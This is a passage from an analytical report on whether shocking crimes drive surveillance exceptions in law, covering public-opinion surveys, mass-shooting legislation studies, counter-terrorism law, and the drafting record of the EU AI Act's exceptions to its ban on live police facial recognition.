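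### People who say the risk never rose

Viscusi and Zeckhauser's surveys cast doubt on whether a shocking attack convinces people that another is likely, which is the first step in the simplest availability explanation of why people accept more surveillance after an attack. Between 2002 and 2004, they asked 333 students whether they thought the risk of a terrorist attack on an airplane over the next year was higher or lower than they had thought before September 11. Only 43% said it was higher. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe the other 57% as showing recollection bias, in which people who have just seen a very surprising disaster believe they had always thought the risk was at least this high.

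Hardly anyone can have thought so. Before the September 11 attacks, Chicago's airports paid $125,000 for $750 million of insurance. Afterwards they paid $6.9 million for $150 million, more than 250 times as much per dollar of cover. Insurers had clearly changed their minds about the risk, and most of the students probably had too, without noticing.

Students who thought the risk had risen were more willing to accept intrusive policies than those who reported no increase. Of the first group, 38% agreed that legal authorities should find it easier to secretly read mail and email or tap phones if the aim was to prevent terrorism, compared with 30% of the second. The gap was similar, about nine percentage points, for profiling airline passengers by characteristics such as race, age and national origin.

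The number of deaths a student expected made much less difference. Expecting 1,000 more deaths from terrorism made a student only about four percentage points more likely to support profiling. Probability neglect predicts this, but people did respond to whether they believed the risk had changed. A police force that wanted wider powers might therefore do better to say that abductions were increasing than that they were common.

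Students answering the profiling question were told that profiling would reduce the risk of terrorism only as much as searching passengers at random, so its only benefit was saving time. Among students told that they would not be singled out, 40% favoured profiling when the alternative was an extra ten minutes in line, and 74% did when it was an extra hour. Students told that they would be singled out gave nearly the same answers. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also put the question to 17 judges, and 15 favoured profiling even if it saved no time. People don't seem to need a vivid threat to give up a civil liberty, although the setting may have made profiling feel like a safety measure.

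Viscusi and Zeckhauser repeated the survey with 910 American adults in the autumn of 2013, a few months after two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon (*Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*, 2017). This time 68% said the risk of terrorism was no higher than they had thought before September 11, and 61% said the same about the Boston bombing. About half gave that answer to both questions. These people were less likely to support surveillance cameras in public places, even after the researchers allowed for age, income, party and the number of deaths they expected. Recollection bias was less strongly linked to support for reading mail and tapping phones.

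The causation could run the other way, since people who dislike surveillance have a motive to believe that nothing has changed. In 2005 Viscusi and Zeckhauser replied that such people could more easily claim that the risk was low, and that the students with recollection bias expected as many deaths as everyone else. But in the 2013 survey people with the bias did expect fewer deaths, which weakens this reply. Neither survey randomly varied how accurately people remembered their old beliefs, which would be hard to do.

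The word "bias" may also be unfair to some respondents. Airport security was much tighter by 2013, so a person could sensibly think an attack on an airplane was less likely than they had feared in 2001. Viscusi and Zeckhauser considered this and doubted that better protection had come close to offsetting what the attacks revealed about the risk.

Even so, the surveys are good evidence that the public does not panic after every attack. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest that the two errors might partly cancel, because availability exaggerates the response to a disaster and recollection bias dampens it. If so, a cascade of support for new police powers may depend on the minority who notice that their fears have grown.

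### Facial recognition for different purposes

Experiments on facial recognition can test the theories more directly by changing the reason police give for using it. Kieslich and Lünich (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, surveyed 983 German citizens in the summer of 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Each person read about police using the technology either live or on recorded footage, and either to catch criminals or to keep a public event safe. People then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the law should ban the technology, require independent audits, or make police register it in a public database.

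Neither the purpose nor whether the footage was live or recorded had a detectable effect on any of the three ratings, although the AI Act prohibits or only regulates a use depending on whether the footage is live or recorded. For the ban, the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect of purpose much larger than a fifth of a point. People who thought the technology discriminates wanted a ban much more, while those who trusted the police or AI wanted one less.

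The experiment doesn't show that the purpose is irrelevant to the public, or that abducted children explain little, because it didn't include a missing child. The purposes it tested, catching criminals and protecting events, are both ordinary police work and unlikely to frighten anyone much. The volunteers also came from a panel that doesn't represent the German population.

Another problem is that each German respondent saw only one of the four uses. McGraw and colleagues told half of the Princeton students that an attack would kill about 50 people and the other half about 300, and both groups assigned the same blame. When people in the later experiments saw attacks of different sizes side by side, the number of casualties mattered a great deal. The Germans might also have distinguished between the four uses if they had read about them together. Legislators negotiating a list of permitted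 purposes do compare them, so they may be more sensitive to purpose than a survey like this implies.

Other surveys do find that purpose matters. Kieslich and Lünich cite a study by Ritchie and colleagues, which found that support for facial recognition in criminal justice in Britain, Australia and the United States depended on how the authorities would use it. They also cite Kostka and colleagues, who found that Germans who worried about terrorism were more likely to support the technology. The second result is only a correlation, and it might arise because people who fear terrorists also tend to be friendly to the police, rather than because a particular threat changed their minds.

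None of this measures opinion about exceptions very well. Someone who wants what the EU adopted, a ban with an exception for abducted children, might reasonably choose either 2 or 5 when asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the law should ban the technology.

A better test would randomly tell people that police were looking for an abducted child, a terrorist or a shoplifter, and ask how much evidence police should need for a search and who should authorize it. It could also tell half of each group how often the crime occurs. If people who read about the child accepted much weaker evidence regardless of how often abductions occur, that would be the kind of probability neglect that makes exceptions broad. If they approved of the search more often but required the same evidence and authorization, dread would explain why the list of permitted purposes includes abducted children, but not why safeguards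 are missing.

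## Studies of lawmaking after rare events

Researchers can't randomly assign disasters to parliaments, so legislators' responses are harder to study than volunteers' answers in experiments. Some of the best data come from American mass shootings, which cause a tiny share of deaths but have happened often enough, in enough states, to allow comparison.

### Gun bills after mass shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills introduced in the fifty states from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared these with a list of mass shootings, defined as incidents in which someone shot dead at least four people for reasons unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime. At least three of the dead had to be neither relatives nor partners of the killer, which excluded most family murders.

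Gun bills might become more common after a shooting because of the shooting, or because they were becoming more common everywhere. Luca and colleagues separated these explanations with a method called difference-in-differences, which uses other states for comparison. Suppose a state normally has 20 gun bills a year and has 25 in the year after a shooting, while the numbers elsewhere rise by 10%. The state would probably have had 22 anyway, so the method attributes three to the shooting. This only works if shootings happen more or less at random, rather than in states that were about to change their gun laws. Of the 32 state characteristics the researchers checked, only higher unemployment was associated with a higher chance of a shooting. When they assigned imaginary shootings to states that had none, the effect disappeared.

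Luca and colleagues estimate that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in a state the following year by 15%, or about 2.4 bills in the average state. Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of American gun deaths over the study period, while suicides made up 56%. They also estimate that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. This second estimate is rough, partly because ordinary homicides don't happen at random and their victims differ from those of mass shootings.

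The laws that passed depended on the party in power. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a shooting. Democratic legislatures passed slightly more gun laws of all kinds, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings with ten or more deaths, and that exception rests on only 11 state-years. The results on loosening and tightening are also less reliable than the count of bills, because the two people who judged each law's direction from a summary often disagreed, which left only 37% of the laws usable.

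A shooting made legislators more likely to act on guns, but what they did depended on the majority's existing views. The year after a gunman attacked Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida allowed teachers and volunteers to carry guns in schools, which is close to an exception clause. Somebody who knew only that a school shooting had occurred could easily have predicted a law restricting guns instead.

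Other evidence suggests that shootings don't change many legislators' minds. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to estimate how strongly each of 14,585 state legislators favoured gun control. They compared 90 legislators whose districts had a mass shooting with legislators whose districts never did. The estimated average change was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a shift of more than about a fifth of the typical difference between legislators. School shootings and shootings with nine or more deaths had no detectable effect either.

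Individual stories can mislead about how a shooting affects local legislators. After a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, news reports described two local Republicans who broke with their party to support strict gun control. One of them, the state senator John McKinney, moved sharply towards gun control on Chen and Kappelman's scale. But shifts that large were as common among legislators with no shooting in their districts. Nearly all of McKinney's shift also came in his 2012 score, although the shooting did not happen until 14 December that year.

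Chen and Kappelman rescale the scores in each state every year against a stable measure of legislators' general ideology, so if a shooting moved a whole legislature by the same amount, the rescaling would probably hide it. Guns are also an unusually partisan subject. One California Republican told the researchers that, according to party leaders, each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat, though Chen and Kappelman couldn't confirm the story. Parties may have less settled positions on facial recognition, in which case a shocking crime could move more votes.

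The two studies are consistent if a shooting mainly changes which bills legislators vote on rather than how they vote. A majority that already wanted looser gun laws would then have an opportunity to pass them.

### Events that focus attention

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws lawmakers' attention to a subject a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 as part of a theory in which problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop separately, so a solution often exists before the problem that makes it popular. In this theory, a law becomes possible when somebody brings the three together during a short window of opportunity.

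Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* and gave the idea of a focusing event a stricter definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues quote in *During Disaster* (2021). A potential focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of future harm, concentrated on a place or community, and known to the public and policy makers at almost the same time. A child abduction that leads the evening news meets every part of this definition.

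Birkland says "potential" because many disasters change nothing. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event usually isn't enough, and that policy windows open as experience of a problem builds up. When an event does matter, it often helps a stalled proposal. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In *The World Changed Today*, Birkland (2004) reached a similar conclusion about the September 11 attacks. Policy makers had been discussing terrorism for years, and most of the changes came from existing ideas, although he saw some innovation in cockpit security.

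In a later conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls his original theory rather mechanistic because it suggested that events teach people about the real problem. He now thinks that a large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it whatever meaning helps its cause. In the debate over gun laws, for example, one side sees a school shooting as proof that there are too many guns, while the other sees it as proof that teachers need them. Events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but they don't create new policies by themselves.

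This theory explains laws after the fact but predicts very little, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. Birkland also acknowledges that his early models measured how much an event expanded discussion, not what people said. Whether an exception is narrow or broad depends on its wording, and counting speeches doesn't measure that.

### A system inspired by one murder

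Lawmakers can pass a law after a disaster without understanding the disaster. One way to test their understanding is to see whether the measure helps in cases like the one that inspired it. Researchers have done this for AMBER Alerts, the American system of urgent public announcements about abducted children. The 1996 abduction and murder of Amber Hagerman in Arlington, Texas, inspired the system.

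*Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes* (Griffin, 2010) analysed 333 cases publicised as successes and concluded that the alerts rarely rescued children from clearly life-threatening situations. The sample should have favoured the system, because its supporters had chosen which cases to publicise. A later article, *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, compared successful alerts with cases in which the child came home safely without the alert's help. The two groups were similar on the factors the researchers could measure, which suggests that few of the children in either group had been in much danger. Griffin, who calls the system "crime control theater", told NBC Connecticut that the best predictor of a child's recovery was the abductor's relationship to the child, not whether police issued an alert.

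The same NBC Connecticut report describes 49 successes. About a quarter came from people who spotted the vehicle, and in 11 the abductor released the child after hearing the alert. Those abductors might never have hurt the children, but nobody can be sure of that. Murders like Amber Hagerman's are also so rare that the system could prevent one every few years with almost no visible effect in a sample of this size. Griffin's results don't rule out such a rescue, but they suggest that most of the successes are much less dangerous cases, and that people who judge the system by them while thinking of Amber Hagerman will overrate it.

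Evidence of this kind is even harder to find for counter-terrorism. *Law, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Terrorism* (Douglas, 2014) describes a 2006 review that started with more than 20,000 works on terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with methods good enough to inspire confidence.

### Counter-terrorism laws across countries

*Legislative Response to International Terrorism* (Epifanio 2011) records which of 30 kinds of regulation, including powers to intercept communications and to hold suspects before charge, 20 Western democracies adopted from 2001 to 2008. Every country strengthened its laws after September 11, but by very different amounts. Britain and the United States adopted the full range, while the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Switzerland were reluctant to restrict civil rights so deeply. The analysis suggests that both the assessed risk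 and domestic politics influenced how far governments went.

Studies of more countries find an even weaker connection between threat and law. Pokalova (2015), in *Legislative Responses to Terrorism*, found that before September 11, states were more likely to pass new counter-terrorism laws when more terrorist organisations operated on their territory. After the attacks, the best predictors were whether a state already had such laws and whether it took part in the War on Terror. Existing laws might predict new ones because officials who already administer counter-terrorism powers tend to ask for more, or because countries with a long history of terrorism have both old laws and good reasons for new ones.

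Governments also copy one another. Shor (2017), in *Why do They Legislate?*, examined 145 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found fairly substantial evidence that laws spread between countries that are close geographically or culturally. Neumayer, Plümper and Epifanio (2014) argue in *The "Peer-Effect" in Counterterrorist Policies* that countries influence one another only when they face a similar level of threat.

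A country that copies another's law can acquire a surveillance power without having a vivid case of its own. Copying also makes the effect of an attack harder to measure. If Denmark copied a law that Britain passed after a bombing, a researcher comparing the two countries would conclude that the bombing had made no difference.

### Powers that agencies already wanted

Douglas compared counter-terrorism law in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and traced it mainly to pressure from the military, police and security agencies for greater powers, rather than to panic. In committee hearings, nearly all the support for wider powers came from the bodies that would use them and people with obvious links to those bodies. Legislatures almost always weakened the government's proposals and hardly ever added powers the government hadn't requested.

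The blame theory predicts this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators compete to satisfy a frightened public. If toughness won many votes, opposition parties would regularly propose harsher laws to embarrass the government, but Douglas found only a few attempts.

He also argues that haste explains less than critics think. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which granted wide powers, was not a response to a recent attack. Canada borrowed heavily from that act when it legislated in a hurry after September 11, yet its law gave the government less power in important respects. Some attacks have led to few or no new laws. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, conservative Republicans who distrusted the FBI joined Democratic civil libertarians to defeat most of the proposed powers against domestic terrorism. Canada, New Zealand and the United States passed no new counter-terrorism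 laws in response to the London bombings of 2005.

Most of the laws that followed September 11 have survived with minor changes. If brief panic had caused them, legislators should have repealed many of them after calming down, as the public does. Half of Americans surveyed just after the Oklahoma City bombing thought they would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, but only 29% thought so two years later. Douglas admits that inertia could explain the laws' survival as well as good judgment could, and that people may leave a power alone because they can't see it doing harm.

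One of his examples counts against his argument. In 2002 Australia's government failed to pass a law letting its security service compel people to answer questions, and it succeeded in 2003 with much stronger safeguards. The delay seems to have improved the law, and a legislature acting within weeks of an attack might have left the safeguards out.

The powers that agencies press for may also be justified. Police may ask for a power because they have seen cases in which they needed it. Agencies that expect legislators to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more than they want, so a weakened bill could still give them everything they hoped for. Douglas notes that governments frequently got all or nearly all they wanted after September 11. The hearings he studied concerned terrorism, where few private groups campaign for wider government powers. Parents of abducted children may well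 campaign for them, so pressure for a child abduction exception could come from outside the police.

### A cause or an open door

The gun research counts bills, laws and votes, and the cross-country research counts counter-terrorism powers. None of these studies counts exceptions in AI law, so they are useful here mostly for suggesting what a researcher would have to measure.

The main problem is to distinguish an event that caused a clause from an event that helped pass a clause somebody had already drafted. A researcher could divide legislatures by whether a shocking abduction happened there and by whether a draft exception existed beforehand. Here are invented results for 40 legislatures, ten in each group, with the number that adopted an exception within two years:

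| | Draft existed | No draft existed |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking abduction | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No such event | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With these numbers, the abduction would matter a lot where a draft was waiting and very little where there was none, so it would have given existing drafts a chance to pass. If abductions caused exceptions on their own, about 7 of the 10 legislatures in the top right, which had an abduction but no draft, would also have adopted one. If police got what they wanted regardless of events, the two numbers in the left-hand column would be about the same.

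The researcher would then have to wait. If, five years later, 7 of the 10 legislatures with a draft and no abduction had also adopted an exception, the abductions would only have sped up the laws, as Birkland thinks events often do.

Dates alone would not show whether an event greatly broadened an exception that was already drafted. For example, police might draft an exception that requires a judge's approval, and the legislature might drop that requirement in the weeks after an abduction. To test whether such events lead to broader exceptions, a researcher would compare each draft with the final text. The researcher would also check whether legislatures kept the requirement when they passed similar drafts with no such event in the recent past.

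Luca and colleagues already have a summary and timeline for every gun bill, so someone could check how many of the extra bills after a shooting repeated proposals that had failed in earlier years. To study exceptions, a researcher would need a record of each clause's purposes, threshold and procedure. Democratic Audit's *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?* (2019) describes a similar project on counter-terrorism laws in five countries from 1980 to 2013, in which researchers read the original legislation and recorded the direction of each change, item by item. Reading laws this closely is slow, but *Measuring Global Counterterrorism Policies*, a project presented at a conference in April 2026, uses language models to classify counter-terrorism laws from around the world, and the same approach might work for exceptions.

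Three difficulties would remain. Luca and colleagues had 169 shootings and 25 years of bills from fifty states, while laws on facial recognition are few and recent, so a table like the one above might have only two or three legislatures in each group. Places with powerful police are also more likely both to have a draft and to pass it, whether or not an abduction occurs. Finally, a published bill shows that someone had the idea by that date, but a police force or ministry may have had its own version for years. Finding the real starting date would mean reading internal papers and early negotiating texts for each law.

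## The drafting record of the EU ban on live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition, with three exceptions. The wording changed several times between 2021 and 2024. The drafts show when each exception appeared, and votes, leaks and press reports from those years show who wanted it.

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments meet, each settle on their own version and then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The exceptions changed as follows:

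| Version | Victims and missing people | Threats | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Potential victims of any crime, "including missing children" | A "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least 3 years |
| Council, December 2022 | Potential victims of any crime | A "specific and substantial" threat to life, health, safety or critical infrastructure, or a terrorist attack | The same 32 types, plus others chosen by each state with a maximum of at least 5 years |
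| Parliament, June 2023 | None | None | None |
| Council's offer, December 2023 | Victims of abduction, trafficking, or sexual exploitation of women and children | An imminent threat to life or safety, or a "specific, genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack | 19 types, at least 4 years |
| Final Act, 2024 | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons | An imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable | 16 types, at least 4 years |

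### Three exceptions from the start

The legal scholar Ni Loideain (2021) described the objectives in the Commission's proposal as broadly defined. The objective concerning suspects was the broadest and covered 32 types of offence, including fraud and trafficking in stolen vehicles. The Commission took the list of offences from the law on the European arrest warrant, which lets the courts of one EU country have a suspect arrested in another.

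Drozdiak's Bloomberg report on the proposal listed the permitted uses as preventing a terror attack, finding missing children and tackling other public security emergencies. The proposal also let police scan a station for a suspected fraudster, which readers would not have guessed from that list.

All three exceptions were in the first published draft, so crimes committed during the negotiations could have helped the exceptions survive but can't explain why they were proposed. The Commission's reasons for choosing them aren't clear from the draft.

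National governments then widened the exceptions. Their common position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), no longer required a threat to be imminent, and it let each state add offences to the list. In an emergency, police could start scanning and ask for permission during the search, and the text set no deadline in hours for the request.

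The same text gave police more power than any other version, yet it dropped the words "including missing children", the article's only mention of the most persuasive case for exceptions. Deleting those words would be strange if missing children had been the main reason governments wanted wide exceptions. The drafters may have thought the words unnecessary, however, since an abducted child is plainly a potential victim of crime.

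### The votes of 2023

Parliament's committees, by contrast, approved a text on 11 May 2023 with no exceptions for live use. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, had tried and failed to restore the Commission's exceptions in committee. It failed again when the whole Parliament voted on 14 June, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

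Under Parliament's ban, police could still have used facial recognition on recorded footage to prosecute serious crimes, with a judge's permission (Pingen, 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*). Abducting a child is a serious crime, so police could probably have searched a station's recordings for the abductor. A live exception would mainly have added speed, along with the chance to find a missing child when nobody suspected a crime.

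The EPP's amendment on missing people, number 801, failed by 268 votes to 300, with 48 abstentions. The EPP also proposed a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law. According to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, the EPP argued in the recital that the benefits of the technology, "particularly children's safety and life", could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. MEPs rejected the recital by 327 votes to 233.

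The recital, which focused most on children's safety, got 35 fewer votes than the amendment that permitted searches for missing people. But members had another reason to prefer the amendment, because it allowed one kind of search, while the recital was a broader defence of live facial recognition.

Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso also report that members backed the blanket ban by 335 to 235, so 33 more members voted for the missing-persons exception than against the ban. A few dozen members may have been willing to make an exception for missing people and for nothing else. A researcher could check this by comparing how the same members voted on each of the EPP's exceptions. But the comparison wouldn't show which members were swayed by the thought of a lost child and which calmly judged this exception to be the least harmful.

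The 300 votes against are also hard to interpret. Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who led Parliament's work on the law with the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, complained that the EPP's amendments broke a compromise the groups had reached in committee. "It's better to respect pacts," he said. Some members may have voted against the exception because their group had agreed to the compromise, whatever they thought about using facial recognition to find missing children.

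A total ban is also a good starting position for bargaining. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Computer Weekly a month earlier that it was hard to know which positions the institutions would refuse to give up. If members expected governments to insist on exceptions, voting against exceptions in June was partly a way to make governments offer concessions for them in December.

### Who argued from which example

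The EPP gave the examples of searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and catching wanted criminals. The missing child got the most attention. The Irish Times opened its report on the vote by asking whether cameras should be allowed to scan passers-by when a child is missing and every moment counts.

AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that campaigns on missing children, had lobbied for the exception and, after Parliament's vote, called on the Commission and the Council to keep supporting it. It argued that more than 250,000 children are reported missing in the EU each year, and that 76% of abducted children who were found dead had been murdered within three hours. The 76% figure covers only abducted children who were killed, not all missing children. But it is still an argument for live searches in particular, because three hours may not be long enough to collect and search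 recordings.

Opponents had vivid examples too. China's network of facial recognition cameras shaped the debate, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote of people becoming walking barcodes. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) also cites early London trials in which, it says, the system repeatedly misidentified people, especially black men, and was right only about 19% of the time. That figure is presumably a share of alerts rather than of faces, and it is far worse than the results in the London force's 2026 log. China's example is of little use for predicting what would happen if a judge let police search for one child for one afternoon, but it is more relevant to what a government could do once it had the cameras.

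National governments made their case mostly in private. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the 27 governments' ambassadors. According to their article, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, the ambassadors argued about national security, prisons, borders and which crimes to list. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted the list of crimes expanded. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones.

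In these papers, France argued that police must be able to search for people by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge, when those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The argument concerned a neighbouring clause on sorting people by their physical characteristics, not the one on live facial recognition, but it shows a government using a frightening case to keep a broad power.

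None of the passages that Maggiore and colleagues quote mentions a missing child. The journalists were looking for evidence that governments had weakened the law, so they may have left out a sympathetic example. But the contrast with the public debate fits what Douglas found in counter-terrorism law, where the demand for powers came mainly from the bodies that would use them. If governments most wanted the exception for suspects, the missing child helped their case but was not their reason for seeking exceptions.

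### The deal in December

The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and only began on the prohibitions at six in the morning. Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted a deal before the European elections and before Hungary took over the chair the following summer. Parliament's negotiators also hoped to finish before their term ended.

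Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published the text that the Council proposed during these talks. By then, governments had already retreated a long way from their 2022 position. They had dropped the open-ended list of offences, restored the word "imminent" and limited the first exception to victims of particular crimes.

The final text tightened the Council's offer further. It removed computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the list of crimes, cut the deadline for requesting permission after an emergency search from 48 hours to 24, and no longer let police postpone their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. But the Council's offer had required a judge's approval, while the final text also accepts approval from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

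The outcome looks like an ordinary compromise. Parliament wanted no listed offences, governments wanted at least 32, and they settled on 16. Environmental crime is one of them, although no campaigner seems to have used it to argue for live facial recognition. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a Presidency note from January, records that the list of prohibitions includes changes ambassadors had accepted before the last round. Governments had thus decided how much they could give up, and Parliament got roughly that.

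Bargaining explains the details of the clause well, but it explains less well why there were exceptions at all. The Commission proposed them before Parliament had a total ban to trade away, although the Commission may have expected governments to demand them.

The drafting record does not clearly explain how the words "missing persons" came to be in the final Act. The EPP's defeated amendment covered missing people, the Council's December offer did not, and the final Act does. Neither the offer nor the Presidency's summary identifies who asked for the change. AMBER Alert Europe had urged negotiators to include missing persons, and its campaign may have led to the change, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

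Parliament approved the whole Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Since only 95 members voted against it or abstained, at least 205 of the 300 who had opposed the missing-persons exception nine months earlier must have voted for the Act or not voted. The exception was a small part of a very long law, so votes for the Act don't show that these members had changed their minds about it.

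### What each exception covers

The first exception permits a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, "as well as the search for missing persons", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. It covers fewer crimes than the Commission's draft, which extended to potential victims of any crime, but it is much wider on missing persons. They need not be children or victims of a crime, and the article does not require any sign that they are in danger.

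The words therefore cover a teenager who hasn't come home from a party and a man with dementia who has wandered out of a care home on a freezing night. Many people would want the police to find him. But the words also cover a woman whose violent husband reports her missing after she leaves him without telling anyone where she is going. Nobody needed to mention such cases to win support for the exception.

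Recital 33 explains the exception more narrowly, referring to certain victims of crime "including missing persons", as if missing people were a type of victim. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a judge who wanted to limit the exception to suspected crimes would have some support, though the article's "as well as" suggests that missing people are a separate category.

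The second exception has two thresholds. For most threats to life or safety, police need to show that the threat is specific, substantial and imminent. For a terrorist attack, a genuine and foreseeable threat is enough. A gang planning to shoot into a crowded nightclub over a debt might kill as many people as a terrorist would, but police trying to stop it would face the stricter test.

This part of the clause looks most like probability neglect, since lawmakers asked for less evidence where the threat was more dreaded. But the negotiators may have borrowed the wording from a 2020 ruling on the storage of phone and internet records, in which the EU's Court of Justice used very similar words about threats to national security. If so, the lower threshold reflects judges' thinking about terrorism at least as much as politicians' fear of it.

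The third exception allows police to locate or identify a suspect in one of the 16 types of crime in the Act's Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, armed robbery and sabotage, but not theft or burglary.

The same act may fall inside the exception in one country and outside it in another. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that none of the 16 offences has a common European definition. Their example is rape, which some member states defined by lack of consent and others, including France at the time, did not.

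Whatever the purpose, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Commission's guidelines as making an exception for terrorist threats, where police may not know whom they are looking for. Giannini and Tas worry about that situation, which they compare to the ticking-bomb scenario. They think "targeted" is vague enough to include people police don't formally suspect of anything.

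Under one of the Act's recitals, the watchlist should also be appropriate for each use. Police looking for a lost child should therefore not load thousands of other wanted faces at the same time, which the London force could do under its own policy.

### Getting permission

The Act's procedure is stricter than the public argument over missing children might suggest. The judge or independent authority can approve a request only on "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the time, area and people strictly required. The decision-maker must weigh the harm expected without the system against the harm to everyone's rights from using it, considering the seriousness, probability and scale of each.

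This counts against the idea that lawmakers thinking about dreadful crimes forgot to ask for evidence. The Council's 2022 text already had nearly identical wording, so the governments that wanted the widest list of purposes had accepted it. However, the Act doesn't say how probable the harm has to be. A judge frightened by the crime could treat a small probability as enough, as many people in the electric shock experiments seem to have done.

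If a stranger takes a girl from a playground, police may want live facial recognition running at the nearest station within half an hour. In a justified emergency, they may start without permission as long as they request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes the guidelines as limiting this route to cases where getting permission first was "effectively and objectively impossible".

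If AMBER Alert Europe is right that the first three hours matter most, police will often use the emergency rule in the same cases that people cited to argue for the exception. A judge would then review the search after its most important part was over. Prior permission would matter more in slower cases, such as a person missing for weeks or a suspect on the run for months, where police also have the least excuse for weak evidence.

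Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. Giannini and Tas note that law enforcement entries go into a part of the database that the public can't see. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, may rest on the system's output alone. Police have to notify two national authorities of each use, but the final text dropped a line from the Council's offer that would have required the annual reports to include the objective of each use.

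### Places the ban doesn't reach

Some police searches need no exception because the ban does not apply to them. The most important gap is national security, which the Act excludes entirely. In November 2022 France told the other governments' ambassadors that it wanted the exclusion for security and defence kept "at all costs", and eight other governments later supported its position. A state that calls its hunt for a terrorist cell a matter of national security could argue that it needs neither the terrorism exception nor a judge's permission under the Act.

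It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the Court of Justice interprets national security exceptions very narrowly. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects the Act's exemptions to have little effect in practice, because national constitutions also protect people's rights.

The ban also leaves out borders. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that the governments' position excluded prisons and border control areas from the definition of a public space, and EDRi says the final Act still excludes borders and migration detention centres. The ban covers only law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in countries where searching for a missing person is an administrative task rather than a criminal investigation, the EU's general data protection law applies instead.

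Governments fought hard for the national security exclusion and for the freedom to use facial recognition at borders, and they got both. The arguments on record for these exceptions don't involve missing children, which suggests that police or security services can keep a power without a vivid example.

### The 2026 amendment and national laws

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this clause alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Article 5 to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This time, concern for children led lawmakers to write a new ban rather than an exception to one. The amendments affect live facial recognition only indirectly. Police can now complete part of their fundamental rights assessment by referring to the data protection assessment they have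 already done, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire to simplify the process.

The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law to permit them. In every other member state, live facial recognition by police has been illegal since the ban began to apply on 2 February 2025. A law permitting it has to specify which of the three objectives police may pursue, which of the 16 offences count, and who gives permission. A state can allow only the first exception, adopt stricter rules than the Act's, or keep a complete ban by passing no law.

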